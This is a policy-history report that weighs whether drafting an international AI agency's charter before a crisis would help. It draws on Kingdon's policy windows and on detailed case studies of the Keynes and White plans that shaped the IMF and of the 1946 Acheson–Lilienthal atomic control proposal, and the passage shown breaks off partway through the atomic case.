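# Drafting international institutions before a crisis: historical record and the case of an AI agency

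## What is an institutional blueprint, and what is a crisis window?

An international institution is a body that governments create by agreement to do something they cannot do alone or do not trust one another to do. For example, the International Monetary Fund lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Each institution has a founding text. Officials drafted some of these texts years before their governments would sign anything, and began others only after a war, an accident or an epidemic had made inaction hard to defend.

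The subject is current because researchers and campaigners have proposed an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI), which governments have not agreed to create. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, examines how a crisis might change that. It starts from two claims: work on binding international rules for AI has stalled, and a major AI-related crisis could quickly shift the political constraints behind the stall. Even if both are true, they leave open what anyone should do before the crisis comes. The history of earlier institutions is the main evidence on that question.

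### Three kinds of blueprint

In this report, a blueprint is a written design for an institution, detailed enough to state its powers, membership, decision rules and duties. A speech calling for "an atomic agency for AI" is not a blueprint, because it doesn't settle who votes, on what, by what majority, or what happens to a member that ignores the result.

Blueprints differ mainly in who wrote them. An official national plan is written within one government's ministries, like the plans that John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White wrote for the British and US treasuries before the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. Such a plan usually has a sponsor from the start, meaning a government, official or organisation that takes up the blueprint and pushes it through negotiation.

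A dormant text is an agreement that states have drafted or partly negotiated but left unadopted until conditions change. Chatham House gives the example of the Kigali Amendment, which added a phase-down of the refrigerant gases known as HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. A full US-led draft existed years before governments came together on the amendment in 2016, and the agreement then moved relatively fast.

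Researchers or campaigners can also write an outside draft, which is treaty or charter text produced without a government mandate. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament specialists produced a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a complete treaty for abolishing nuclear arms. Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations, but the nuclear-armed states have never negotiated on it. Finding a sponsor is the hard part for an outside draft, which may be received politely without gaining one.

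A blueprint for AI must also specify which systems it covers. The usual target is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A common way to identify these models is a compute threshold, a limit in a rule or treaty based on the number of operations used to train a model. Because the most capable models change from year to year, a threshold fixed in a treaty can stop identifying them correctly until somebody amends it.

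### Problems, solutions and politics

The most widely used explanation of why it matters when a text is written comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon built his theory from interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy in the United States (Birkland, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, 2019). He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, published in 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways (Brookings, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). On this model, many people start with a solution and look for a problem to attach it to.

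*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes Kingdon's version as three separate streams. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that importance alone does not secure that attention. The same thing can also look like a different problem from one decade to the next. Tobacco, for example, has been seen as a popular product with economic benefits, a legal but harmful substance, and part of a public health epidemic. The policy stream holds the proposals that people inside and outside government are working on. The politics stream includes factors such as the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who is in office.

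Each stream moves at its own pace. A policy window is an often brief opportunity to join all three, or "couple" them, in Kingdon's term. A worsening statistic, a sudden disaster or a change of government can open a window. If one stream is missing, little happens. In the HFC case, the problem was known and the draft existed before the political conditions were right.

Kingdon calls the person who does this joining a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, energy and resources in getting a favoured proposal adopted. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes his description of entrepreneurs who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, says that they frame the problem so that policymakers care about it, have a workable solution ready beforehand, and adapt to the window they get.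 In a large political system they are like surfers waiting for a big wave, though in a small one they can sometimes make the wave themselves.

A solution has to be ready in advance because attention moves quickly from issue to issue, whereas, on Cairney's reading of Kingdon, a viable proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. As the proposal circulates during those years, people object, the drafters modify it, and those who will eventually have to accept it get used to the idea. This is probably the best theoretical argument for drafting early, but it favours a text that has circulated and received some criticism over a polished charter that nobody outside one research group has read, however early that charter was written.

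It is also unclear how far Kingdon's account of Washington applies to diplomacy. He was explaining how an issue reaches the agenda in one country, not how dozens of governments come to ratify a charter. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg report in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that later scholars have applied the framework to international policymaking and to stages after agenda-setting, in a literature of at least 645 articles between 2000 and 2022. For the decision stage, some of these scholars add a second coupling, in which an office-holder such as a minister, whom they call a political entrepreneur, becomes convinced of a proposal and then seeks votes for it through concessions, package deals and manipulation. A sponsor does much the same in an international negotiation. This suggests that governments will seldom adopt the drafters' text unchanged.

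DeLeo and colleagues repeat an earlier review's complaint that scholars who use the framework's terms do not all share its definitions, and most applications are single case studies. In hindsight, almost any success can look like three streams meeting. The framework is therefore useful for sorting the facts of a case, but it is weak evidence that a draft was decisive.

### Windows, focusing events and critical junctures

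A crisis window is a short period after a shock in which governments will consider changes they would normally refuse. It is one kind of policy window. According to Chatham House, it can close when attention shifts, the usual political constraints and authority return, interests retrench, or a new crisis arrives.

The shock itself is called a focusing event. Kingdon used the term loosely for disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland limits it to disasters, and defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to elites and the public at the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects have played out. In his own studies, he looked for those effects over the following two years.

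The event is a specific occurrence, and the window is a political opening that may follow it. Birkland stresses that an event does not guarantee policy change. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 revived debates about nuclear power in Japan, the United States and Europe, but different countries drew different conclusions. He also describes how people with a proposal hurry to attach it to the event, while their opponents try to slow things down until alarm gives way to a discussion of costs. The length of a window therefore depends partly on this contest, and having a text ready presumably helps the side that wants to act quickly.

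Critical junctures belong to a different literature, the study of how institutions persist. Scholars in this field usually describe long stable periods, in which early choices reinforce themselves and become hard to reverse, interrupted by short phases in which much more is possible. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen define such a phase as a relatively short period in which people's choices are far more likely to affect the outcome of interest than they were before or will be afterwards. "Short" means short relative to the legacy, so a decade can count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. In a later handbook chapter, *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia finds that the competing definitions share at least an interest in events of the distant past that shape outcomes long afterwards.

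A critical juncture differs from a window in having lasting effects. Participants can often tell within days that a window is open, but they may use it to pass only a minor regulation that everyone forgets. Historians have to judge later whether the same months were a critical juncture for some institution.

Capoccia and Kelemen add two cautions that apply here. First, a juncture belongs to a particular institution, so a war can remake the monetary order and leave another field unchanged. Second, a juncture need not end in change. An episode still counts if governments seriously considered a new arrangement and rejected it, and leaving out such near misses biases the sample. A list of successful institutions that had drafts behind them would therefore prove very little. The record also has to include the failed 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy.

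### The ideas that are lying around

People who argue for drafting early often quote the economist Milton Friedman. In his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when one occurs "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the basic job of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until the politically impossible became inevitable.

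This is an assertion, and the preface around it offers mixed support. The book had listed fourteen government activities that Friedman considered unjustified. Twenty years later, he could name only one that the government had ended, peacetime conscription, and policy on many of the others had moved further from his principles. He also attributed the change in the climate of opinion to experience, including inflation, high taxes and the Vietnam War, and expressly not to books.

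Friedman's remark contains two claims. The first is that crises bring reform, which economists have tested on roughly the kind of reform he wanted. Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found some support at the extremes. Countries did better after very high inflation or black-market premiums than after moderately high ones. They found nothing similar when they measured crisis by budget deficits, current account deficits or shrinking income per head. Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, followed 70 countries from 1973 to 2006 and compared market liberalisation in the year of a financial crisis and the four years after it with liberalisation at other times. Crises had no significant effect in democracies but led to less liberalisation in autocracies, which the researchers attributed to rulers who feared for their position and wanted to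 please vested economic interests.

These results weaken any confident forecast that a crisis will bring reform. They are limited evidence about international agencies, since opening up a domestic economy differs from founding a treaty body. The studies also don't test the other half of Friedman's remark, because neither separates crises in which somebody had a worked-out proposal ready from those in which nobody did. Evidence on that has to come from individual cases.

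### Two strategies and four tests

There are two broad strategies for AI. One, the founding-moment strategy, is to prepare a central institution that governments can create in one step when a crisis permits it. Supporters of this strategy would finish drafting an AI agency's charter now and keep it current until enough governments were willing to sign.

An incremental strategy means building small or weak institutions before any crisis and strengthening them over time. It might begin with technical exchange between national AI safety institutes and leave binding powers for later.

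Four tests, applied to each historical case, help to show how much a prepared plan contributed.

The first is lead time, the time between the first detailed draft and the opening of the political opportunity. It is negative if drafting starts after the opening. If preparation matters, cases with a long lead time should on average have gone better than improvised ones. Both dates take some judgement; an early memorandum, for example, may be too vague to count as a blueprint. A long lead time may also mean only that nobody wanted the institution for years.

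The next question is how much of the draft survived. The comparison should cover the powers, membership, decision rules and duties that make a text a blueprint, because a draft can keep its name and most of its wording and still lose the one clause that would have given the institution any force.

The third test is who sponsored the draft and how much power they had. Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate why this matters with the side of the road people drive on. In much of Europe, this owes more to an official keep-right rule in Paris in 1794, and to Napoleon's armies, which carried it abroad, than to the many small chance events that economists have used to explain it. A sponsor's power also makes success harder to interpret, because a government strong enough to push its blueprint through might have got much the same institution with a text its lawyers wrote in a month.

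The last test is to consider what would probably have happened without the draft. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that such counterfactuals are especially important in the study of critical junctures, because more outcomes were possible at those moments. They reconstruct the decisions step by step to establish which options were available and viable to the people who made them. For a blueprint, that means checking whether a rival text existed, whether an existing organisation could have produced one before the window closed, and how much the leading governments wanted a deal anyway. The answer will always be an estimate, but this test bears most directly on Friedman's claim, because a draft can have a long lead time, a strong sponsor and most of its clauses intact and still have made no difference.

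## How did the Keynes and White plans shape the IMF?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is probably the strongest case for drafting early. The British and US treasuries each wrote a detailed plan well before the conference that created it, senior officials promoted both plans, and governments then adopted an institution that still exists. But the United States had most of the money, so it is hard to tell how much the drafting contributed.

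Both plans responded to the economic failures between the two world wars. Before 1914, under the gold standard, a country that kept spending more abroad than it earned had to cut wages and prices at home. Frieden (2019), in *The Political Economy of the Bretton Woods Agreements*, puts some of these cuts at 25% or more within a couple of years. Governments could impose them because few workers had a vote or a union. By the 1920s many workers had both, and big firms and organised labour had made prices and wages much less flexible. Attempts to restore the old system collapsed in the Depression. The delegates at Versailles in 1919 had largely assumed that the pre-war economy would return, and the officials who planned for the next peace wanted to avoid repeating that mistake.

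### Three years of drafts

John Maynard Keynes, then advising the British Treasury, wrote the first version of his plan in September 1941, although the Bank of England's *Bretton Woods* (1949), part of an internal history of the war, dates it to 9 August. By the end of January 1942 he was on his fourth draft, and four or five senior Bank officials had written notes on the scheme, none of them really favourable. They worried that the countries of the sterling area, which kept their reserves in London, might leave if they could bank with an international body instead. Keynes revised the text to keep a link with London, but this only partly satisfied the officials.

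Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury's director of monetary research, had a draft of his plan by the spring of 1942. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, took it to President Roosevelt in May, and Roosevelt told him to keep studying it with the State Department and other agencies. When Morgenthau invited the Federal Reserve to join, its economist Goldenweiser advised his chairman to take part "to the fullest extent" (Goldenweiser, 1942, *Conference on International Stabilisation Fund and Bank*). White's plan therefore had a cabinet-level sponsor months before the US government formally sent it abroad.

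The British passed Keynes's plan to Washington informally in August 1942 and discussed it with the Dominions and India that autumn. The State Department sent White's plan to the British on 1 February 1943, and the US Treasury gave copies to the Soviet Union and China. On 26 February the British explained their own plan to finance ministers and other representatives of 16 countries. After that, according to the Bank of England's history, nobody thought the existence of two plans could stay secret for long. Both governments published their plans in April 1943.

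A year of expert talks followed, ending in the Joint Statement of April 1944, a set of principles for a single fund. Time magazine described it as the work of about 100 experts from 34 nations. In May the House of Commons debated a motion, recorded in Hansard's *Monetary Policy*, that called the statement "a suitable foundation for further international consultation". A smaller group of delegations reviewed amendments at Atlantic City in June. From 1 to 22 July, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's charter. The Articles entered into force on 27 December 1945, once governments with at least 65% of the total quotas had signed.

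### Keynes's Clearing Union

Keynes's *Proposals for an International Clearing Union* (1942) started from ordinary banking. When one customer of a bank pays another customer of the same bank, the bank lowers one balance and raises the other, and no money leaves the bank. If every central bank had an account at a single institution, that institution could never run short, because whatever one member paid out would arrive in another member's account. Keynes called the institution the International Clearing Union and its unit of account bancor. Bancor would have a gold value that the founders could change. Countries could exchange gold for bancor, but they could not demand gold back.

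A country that bought more abroad than it sold would run an overdraft with the Union, and one that sold more would build up a credit. No country would have to pay anything in beforehand. Each country's overdraft would be limited to a quota, which Keynes suggested basing on the sum of its exports and imports, averaged over three pre-war years. In the version published in 1943, the suggested quota was 75% of that sum, according to Riddle (1943) in *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study comparing the two plans.

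The conditions tightened as a country borrowed more. It could not increase its overdraft by more than a quarter of its quota in a year without permission from the Union's governing board. If the overdraft averaged more than a quarter of the quota for at least a year, the country could devalue its currency by up to 5% on its own authority. Before letting the overdraft pass half the quota, the board could require the country to devalue, control capital outflows, or surrender some gold. If the overdraft passed three-quarters of the quota, the board could ask for corrective measures, and after two years without improvement it could declare the country in default.

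Keynes also wanted surplus countries to act, which was much less usual. He explained why in a memorandum quoted in the Bank of England history. If a country that makes up a fifth of the world economy loses gold to the rest, the gold leaves an economy a quarter the size of the one it enters, so the pressure at home is probably four times the pressure abroad. The disparity is worse for a country with a tenth or a twentieth of the world economy. The debtor also has to adjust, while the creditor can simply keep the gold.

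He therefore proposed an annual charge of 1% on the part of any balance, debt or credit, above a quarter of quota, and a further 1% on the part above half. A country whose credit stayed above half its quota for a year also had to discuss remedies with the board. Keynes's suggested remedies were easier credit at home, a higher exchange rate or higher wages, lower tariffs, and loans to poorer countries. His discipline for creditors was milder than its later reputation suggests, since the surplus country kept the final decision and he described the charges as "not absolutely essential to the scheme".

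Under the plan, creditors would in effect have committed to open-ended lending. Riddle calculated that if every country except the enemy states joined, the quotas would add up to about $30 billion, with the United States holding about 14% of them. If the United States were the only creditor and every other member borrowed to the limit, it would be owed nearly $26 billion. Riddle did not expect that to happen, but thought debts might reach half that figure after some years.

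Keynes had ambitious plans for the Union. It might finance post-war relief and stocks of commodities, and it could freeze the account of a country that defied an international police force. He doubted that anyone would ever complete a comprehensive scheme except through "a single act of creation", which the unity and hope of victory would make possible. This is an early and clear statement of what this report calls the founding-moment strategy.

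### White's Stabilization Fund

White's draft, the *Suggested Plan for a United Nations Stabilization Fund* (1942), relied on a pool of money paid in by members. The fund would hold gold and members' currencies and securities, and would sell one member's currency to another that needed it. According to the Bank of England history, the 1943 version required each country to pay half its quota before operations began: 12.5% of the quota in gold, 12.5% in its own currency and 25% in its government's securities. The fund could borrow more if members agreed, but unlike the Clearing Union, it could not create money.

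A country drew on the pool by buying the foreign currency it needed with its own. White's 1942 draft capped the fund's holdings of the buyer's currency at the country's whole original contribution. Members with four-fifths of the votes had to approve any holdings above that cap, and the country then had to accept the measures the fund recommended for correcting its deficit.

Creditors' liabilities were capped. In Riddle's example, if the US quota were $2 billion, the United States would owe the fund $2 billion and could decline to lend more. If the fund began to run out of dollars, it would publish or circulate a report on the causes and ration the dollars it had left. The fund would not charge countries on their surpluses.

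White's plan was strict about exchange rates and controls. It required members to remove restrictions on foreign exchange within a year of joining or of the end of hostilities, whichever came later, unless the fund approved the restrictions. Members could change their exchange rates only with the fund's consent. White also suggested letting the fund formally disapprove of a member's domestic monetary or price policy by a four-fifths vote, although he expected countries to resist this.

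The introduction to White's plan, which Goldenweiser received with Morgenthau's covering memorandum, gives practical reasons for starting early. Officials had to perfect a plan, several governments had to consider it, each legislature had to act, and the new agencies had to hire staff. White thought this might take a year. Since no one knew when the war would end, he thought it would be a mistake to wait until the end was in sight. He also wanted the plan to help the war effort. He thought people in allied and occupied countries would fight harder if they believed that victory would not bring back the Depression.

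White's draft was detailed enough to count as a blueprint, but he meant it to open a negotiation and did not expect the text to survive. He wrote that no group of economists from one country could draft something that several governments would accept, and that some of his provisions "may not stand the test of political reality". He deliberately left the formal charter to lawyers and economists, who would write it after governments had agreed on the essential points.

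### One country under both plans

Suppose a country has a quota of $600 million in the Clearing Union and runs an average overdraft of $360 million over a year. A quarter of its quota is $150 million and half is $300 million. At the rates in Keynes's text, the annual charge in millions of dollars is:

1% × (360 − 150) + 1% × (360 − 300) = 2.1 + 0.6 = 2.7

The $2.7 million charge is 0.75% of the overdraft. A country with a credit of $360 million would pay the same amount, even though the other members would owe it money. The charge is so small that the rules on borrowing probably mattered more. Without permission, the debtor could borrow at most $150 million a year, so it would have needed more than two years to reach $360 million. By then its debt would be above half its quota, and the board could impose conditions.

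White's quotas were much smaller than Keynes's. A country with a 2% share would have had a quota of $600 million under Keynes's plan, which totaled $30 billion, and $100 million under White's, at his minimum total of $5 billion. The comparison is approximate because the plans used different formulas to set each country's share.

Under the 1942 draft, the fund could hold up to $100 million of that country's currency. If $25 million of the original contribution had been in its own currency, the country could draw another $75 million. The revised draft of August 1943 eventually allowed the fund to hold a member's currency and securities up to twice its quota, or $200 million in this case. If the country had paid a quarter of its contribution in gold, the fund would start with $75 million of its currency and securities, so the country could draw $125 million. White's fund would have covered between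 a fifth and just over a third of the $360 million deficit.

White's 1943 version was no stricter than Keynes's plan relative to quota. Of the $125 million, $25 million only replaced the gold the country had put in, so its net borrowing came to $100 million, or one full quota, which was also Keynes's limit. The plans differed for borrowers mostly because White's total was one-sixth as large as Keynes's. They differed more for countries in surplus, because White capped what those countries had to lend and charged them nothing.

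### What the Articles kept

The table compares the two plans with the IMF charter that delegates agreed to at Bretton Woods, which appears in the United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference's *Final Act and Related Documents* (1944).

| | Keynes, 1942–43 | White, 1942–43 | Articles, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | About $30 billion | At least $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Source of money | Overdrafts in bancor | Gold, currencies and securities paid in by members | Gold and currencies paid in by members |
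| New currency unit | Bancor | Unitas | None |
| Limit on borrowing | Overdraft up to the quota, growing by at most a quarter of quota a year | Holdings of the borrower's currency up to its contribution, later up to twice its quota | Holdings up to twice quota, rising by at most a quarter of quota a year |
| Charge on surpluses | 1%, then a further 1% | None | None |
| Other pressure on surplus countries | Talks with the board | Report and rationing if a currency ran short | Formal declaration that a currency is scarce, after which others may restrict dealings in it |
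| Exchange rate changes without consent | 5%, for countries with large overdrafts | None in 1942; 10% during the first three years in the 1943 revision | 10% from the initial value |
| Votes | In proportion to quota | 100 per country plus one per $1 million of quota, with a cap of 20% | 250 per country plus one per $100,000 of quota |

The IMF's basic design is White's. Members pay in, the total is fixed, and a creditor's liability is limited to its quota. Some of White's wording also survived. His 1942 draft allowed changes in exchange rates only to correct "a fundamental disequilibrium", and the Articles use the same phrase.

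The British got some of what they wanted. The limit on how fast a country could borrow, a quarter of its quota in twelve months, matches the one in Keynes's draft. British officials had also asked for the freedom to move an exchange rate by 10%, which countries were given. The Spectator (1944), commenting on the Joint Statement, called it White's plan "very much whittled down" and thought countries had more latitude over their exchange rates than under either original plan. White also lost his proposed currency unit, unitas, which would have been worth $10 in gold. The British had wanted to keep a unit of this kind in the hope that the fund might one day create credit.

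The IMF's final size was nearer White's figure than Keynes's, and close to the $8 billion that Canadian experts had suggested in their compromise plan of July 1943. A country with 2% of the total would have had a quota of $176 million. If it paid a quarter of its quota in gold, it could eventually draw $220 million, at $44 million a year. This was almost twice what it could have drawn under the revised White plan, but still well short of a deficit of $360 million.

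### Why the American design won

Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes?*, gives two reasons why the IMF looks much more like White's plan than Keynes's. The first is that the United States was in a far stronger economic position. The second is that White was more multilateral than Keynes and gave higher priority to monetary discipline.

*Memorandum by Coombs* (Coombs, 1943), a September 1943 report to the Australian government on talks with Treasury officials in Washington and London, gives good evidence for the first reason. The Americans had said there was no chance of persuading Congress to accept a Clearing Union. They insisted on a scheme with contributions, control in relation to those contributions, exchange rates set in advance and changed only with substantial agreement, and a definite limit on US obligations. In London, Coombs found that British officials had apparently accepted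 White's plan as at least the basis for an agreement. Keynes told him that he and White could agree, and that the real difficulty would be American banks and Congress.

So the British had given up the central idea of the Clearing Union ten months before Bretton Woods. Coombs was a useful witness, since Australia had reservations about both plans. But he was relying on what officials told him, and negotiators often cite a difficult legislature to avoid a concession. Even so, it is hard to imagine Congress accepting a potential liability of many billions of dollars in a body where the United States had 14% of the votes and the British Empire 35%. The Spectator (1943) had noticed that each author's formula gave his own side the most votes. In the version of White's plan it described, the United States had 25% and the British Empire less than 20%.

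American power does not explain every clause, though. A limit on US lending followed from the country's position as the main creditor. Strict rules on other countries' exchange rates and controls are harder to explain by that position alone, and White's own commitment to discipline may have mattered there. Bitsen argues similarly in *Engineering of Global Monetary Orders* that a system with less gold, or even one that used bancor, could also have protected American interests. If so, the text depended partly on who drafted it at the US Treasury, where Morgenthau had told colleagues that he wanted all foreign affairs in White's brain.

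The clearest support for Boughton's claim that White was more multilateral is how each man wanted to found the institution. Keynes proposed that the United States and Britain design the Union and then invite the Soviet Union and perhaps a few others to join as founders. He wanted to avoid the "delays and confused counsels of an international conference". Under his plan, the founders might be able to outvote all other members for the first five years. In his introduction, White instead called for experts from many governments to rework the plan, and Morgenthau asked Roosevelt to consider a conference of finance ministers.

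Broader consultation probably made the IMF easier for smaller countries to join. The New Zealand Government reported that officials from most countries at the conference had already held preliminary discussions. There is less evidence that consultation determined which of the two designs prevailed. Britain had also shown its plan to the Dominions and the European allies, and the main bargaining remained between Britain and the United States. Coombs expected the other countries to be given whatever plan the two agreed on, and this is mostly what happened.

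Another explanation, argued by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry in 1992, is that a community of British and American experts influenced by Keynesian economics made the settlement possible. In Bitsen's summary of this view, Keynes and White had basically the same ideas about the monetary system, and the tension came from their governments. The plans give this view some support. Riddle found their objectives similar, and so did Coombs, although he disliked features of both. Both plans aimed for stable exchange rates with some room for change, extra reserves for countries in difficulty, and fewer of the controls and competitive devaluations of the 1930s.

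Shared ideas help explain why the two governments could agree at all within three years, but not why the agreement took White's form, since on Ikenberry's account Keynes and White wanted much the same thing. The explanations based on power and on ideas therefore seem more compatible than the academic dispute between them suggests.

Frieden also points to domestic politics. The number of democracies had risen from fewer than a dozen in the 1890s to around twenty-five by 1920, and their voters would not accept a monetary system that required mass unemployment to defend the currency. Negotiators therefore had to combine an open world economy with room for national economic policy. British and American negotiators both faced this pressure, and both plans reflect it. Each country also had its own concerns. US officials told Coombs that a binding duty to maintain employment would make Congress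 suspicious of the scheme, so the Articles mention high employment as a purpose of the IMF but don't oblige any member to achieve it. In Britain, the Bank of England wanted to protect the sterling area and the government's right to change the value of the pound.

Of these explanations, American power, exercised largely through Congress, best accounts for the choice between the designs. Britain's final acceptance also fits this explanation, because in December 1945 Parliament approved the Articles together with a large American loan that Britain badly needed.

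### What the drafting added

If American power decided which plan won, one way to check whether the plans themselves made much difference is to consider what would have happened without each one.

Without Keynes's plan, there would almost certainly still have been a fund like the IMF, because White's draft had a sponsor. But Britain would have negotiated from a weaker position. It won amendments by giving up a complete rival scheme, and it might have won fewer if it had only had objections to White's text. Without White's plan, the only detailed text in 1942 would have been Keynes's, which Congress would not have accepted. The US Treasury could have written another plan, but it would have started later and perhaps used Keynes's concepts as the framework.

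White guessed that it would take a year to turn a proposal into a working agency. It took about three years and seven months from Morgenthau's approach to Roosevelt in May 1942 to the entry into force of the Articles, and the IMF made its first loan only in 1947. If nobody had drafted anything until the war ended in August 1945, a process of the same length would have ended in the spring of 1949, after the Cold War had divided the wartime allies. The proposed International Trade Organization, whose charter governments finished only in 1948, never came into existence. The Soviet Union sent delegates to Bretton Woods in 1944 but had declined to join the IMF by the time the Articles took effect.

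If governments had started only after 1945, the emergency might have made them work faster, but they might also have settled for something smaller. Riddle's study ended with an alternative, the key-country approach, which would begin by stabilising the few currencies most important to world trade. A hurried negotiation could easily have stopped at this incremental strategy. The dates make it likely that the early start helped the United States and Britain get a general agreement while they wanted one.

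Preparation also made the conference manageable, since forty-four delegations could not have invented a monetary system in three weeks. They instead amended a text whose main principles experts had already agreed. De Larosière and Hanke describe a carefully organised meeting at which White chaired the commission on the IMF and Keynes the one on the World Bank. About a fifth of the delegates made most of the substantive contributions. This arrangement was efficient and gave White control over the commission that mattered most to the United States.

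Keynes and White both drafted their plans during the war, which lasted long enough for several rounds of criticism. Keynes's first draft came almost three years before Bretton Woods, and *The Bretton Woods Proposals*, a US government pamphlet, also refers to three years of study by technical staff. But if the window opened in December 1941, when the United States entered the war and its government became willing to plan a new order, Keynes had a lead of only about three months and White had almost none. The case supports making good use of the time within a long crisis. It is weaker evidence of how useful a draft would be in a crisis that lasts a few weeks, and it offers little encouragement to outside drafters, since both men worked for the treasuries that would negotiate.

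### What the planners did not foresee

The planners expected the transition to peace to be much shorter than it was. White's 1942 draft allowed members one year to remove exchange restrictions, and the Articles extended this to several years. Britain made sterling convertible into dollars in July 1947, as its American loan required, and had to stop after about five weeks because its reserves were running out. Most of western Europe restored convertibility only at the end of 1958. Riddle had warned in 1943 that trying to stabilise all currencies immediately after the war would meet serious obstacles.

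Europe also needed far more dollars than the IMF could lend, and the United States met much of that need through the Marshall Plan, a separate aid programme. Frieden notes that the Marshall Plan also made the World Bank's role in reconstruction irrelevant. The Bank turned to development, its other original purpose.

The most important oversight was that neither plan prepared for other countries holding dollars as their main reserve, with the United States supplying them by running deficits. The limit on creditors' obligations made sense if the United States was going to be the permanent creditor. Machlup, in *Plans for Reform of the International Monetary System*, shows how quickly dollar reserves grew. Between 1949 and 1960, the gold held by the monetary authorities of the non-communist countries rose by $4.9 billion, or 15%, while their holdings of foreign currency, mostly dollars, rose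 by $11.1 billion, or 106%.

Other countries needed more dollars as their trade grew, but the more they held, the less believable it was that the United States could exchange them all for gold at the official price. The economist Robert Triffin described this problem in 1960. In 1971 President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating against one another. Neither Keynes nor White had designed his institution for floating rates, but the IMF survived, with new rules and a larger role as a lender to countries in crisis.

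Keynes had wanted an international currency whose quantity depended on the needs of world trade rather than on gold mining or one country's policies. In 1969 IMF members partly adopted this idea by amending the Articles to create special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that exists only as entries in the IMF's books. The IMF allocates SDRs to members in proportion to their quotas, and a member that needs foreign currency can exchange its SDRs for it with another member. The IMF made the first allocation in January 1970.

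SDRs resemble bancor in that countries create them by agreement, without paying anything in, and only official institutions can hold them. But the Clearing Union would have created bancor automatically whenever a country ran an overdraft, whereas a new allocation of SDRs needs 85% of IMF votes, which gives the United States a veto. Keynes would also have charged countries for building up large credits, while a country with more SDRs than its allocation earns interest on the excess.

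The 1942 text's contribution to the 1969 amendment is hard to judge. Economists had produced many other reform plans by then, and the shortage of reserves would have pushed governments towards some new asset anyway. SDRs never replaced the dollar. The IMF keeps its accounts in SDRs, but at the end of 1999 its general department held only 2.5 billion of them, alongside usable national currencies worth 92.4 billion SDRs.

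## Why did the Acheson–Lilienthal report not lead to an atomic agency?

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 was the first detailed design for an international agency to control atomic energy. Within three months the United States had presented a modified version to the United Nations, and by the end of the year the talks had in effect failed. Work on the report began five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the crisis window was already open, whereas officials had prepared the Keynes and White plans before governments were ready for them.

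James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, appointed a five-man committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, on 7 January 1946. According to the committee's covering letter (Acheson 1946, in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*), the members decided at their first meeting that they could not discuss safeguards without a plan to attach them to. On 23 January they appointed five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was the only physicist, and the other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They finished on 16 March, just over seven weeks later.

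The Acheson–Lilienthal report came about seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Keynes, by contrast, had started drafting a little before the opportunity to create a new institution arose.

### Earlier proposals and the effect of secrecy

In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr sent President Roosevelt a memorandum warning of an arms race after the war. Bohr wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that he gave no specifics on verification, raw materials, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

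Two months later Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, wrote to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. Their only concrete suggestion was for countries to share scientific information and let an international organisation carry out inspections.

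Bush went further in November 1945 with a plan in three stages. First, a UN agency would spread basic scientific knowledge. Next, UN inspections would begin while countries gradually exchanged information about their mines and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December a State Department group under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky made one important change, allowing each stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took this version to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission that would study the problem, but the plan was still far from a detailed design.

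Secrecy is the main reason no better plan existed. Until August 1945 only a small circle of officials and scientists knew about the bomb, and most of the officials were busy ending the war with Japan and arranging the peace in Europe. Stimson stated the problem of post-war control clearly in April 1945, but Zaidi and Dafoe found little serious thinking about solutions until the bomb became public. When Stimson took a memorandum on control to the cabinet that September, some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb.

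Secrecy also affected the UN Charter, which governments did finish in time. They signed it in June 1945, about three weeks before the first atomic test, and gave each of five great powers a veto in the Security Council. Hardly any of the delegates could have known about the bomb. A year later, that veto became the main public dispute in the atomic talks.

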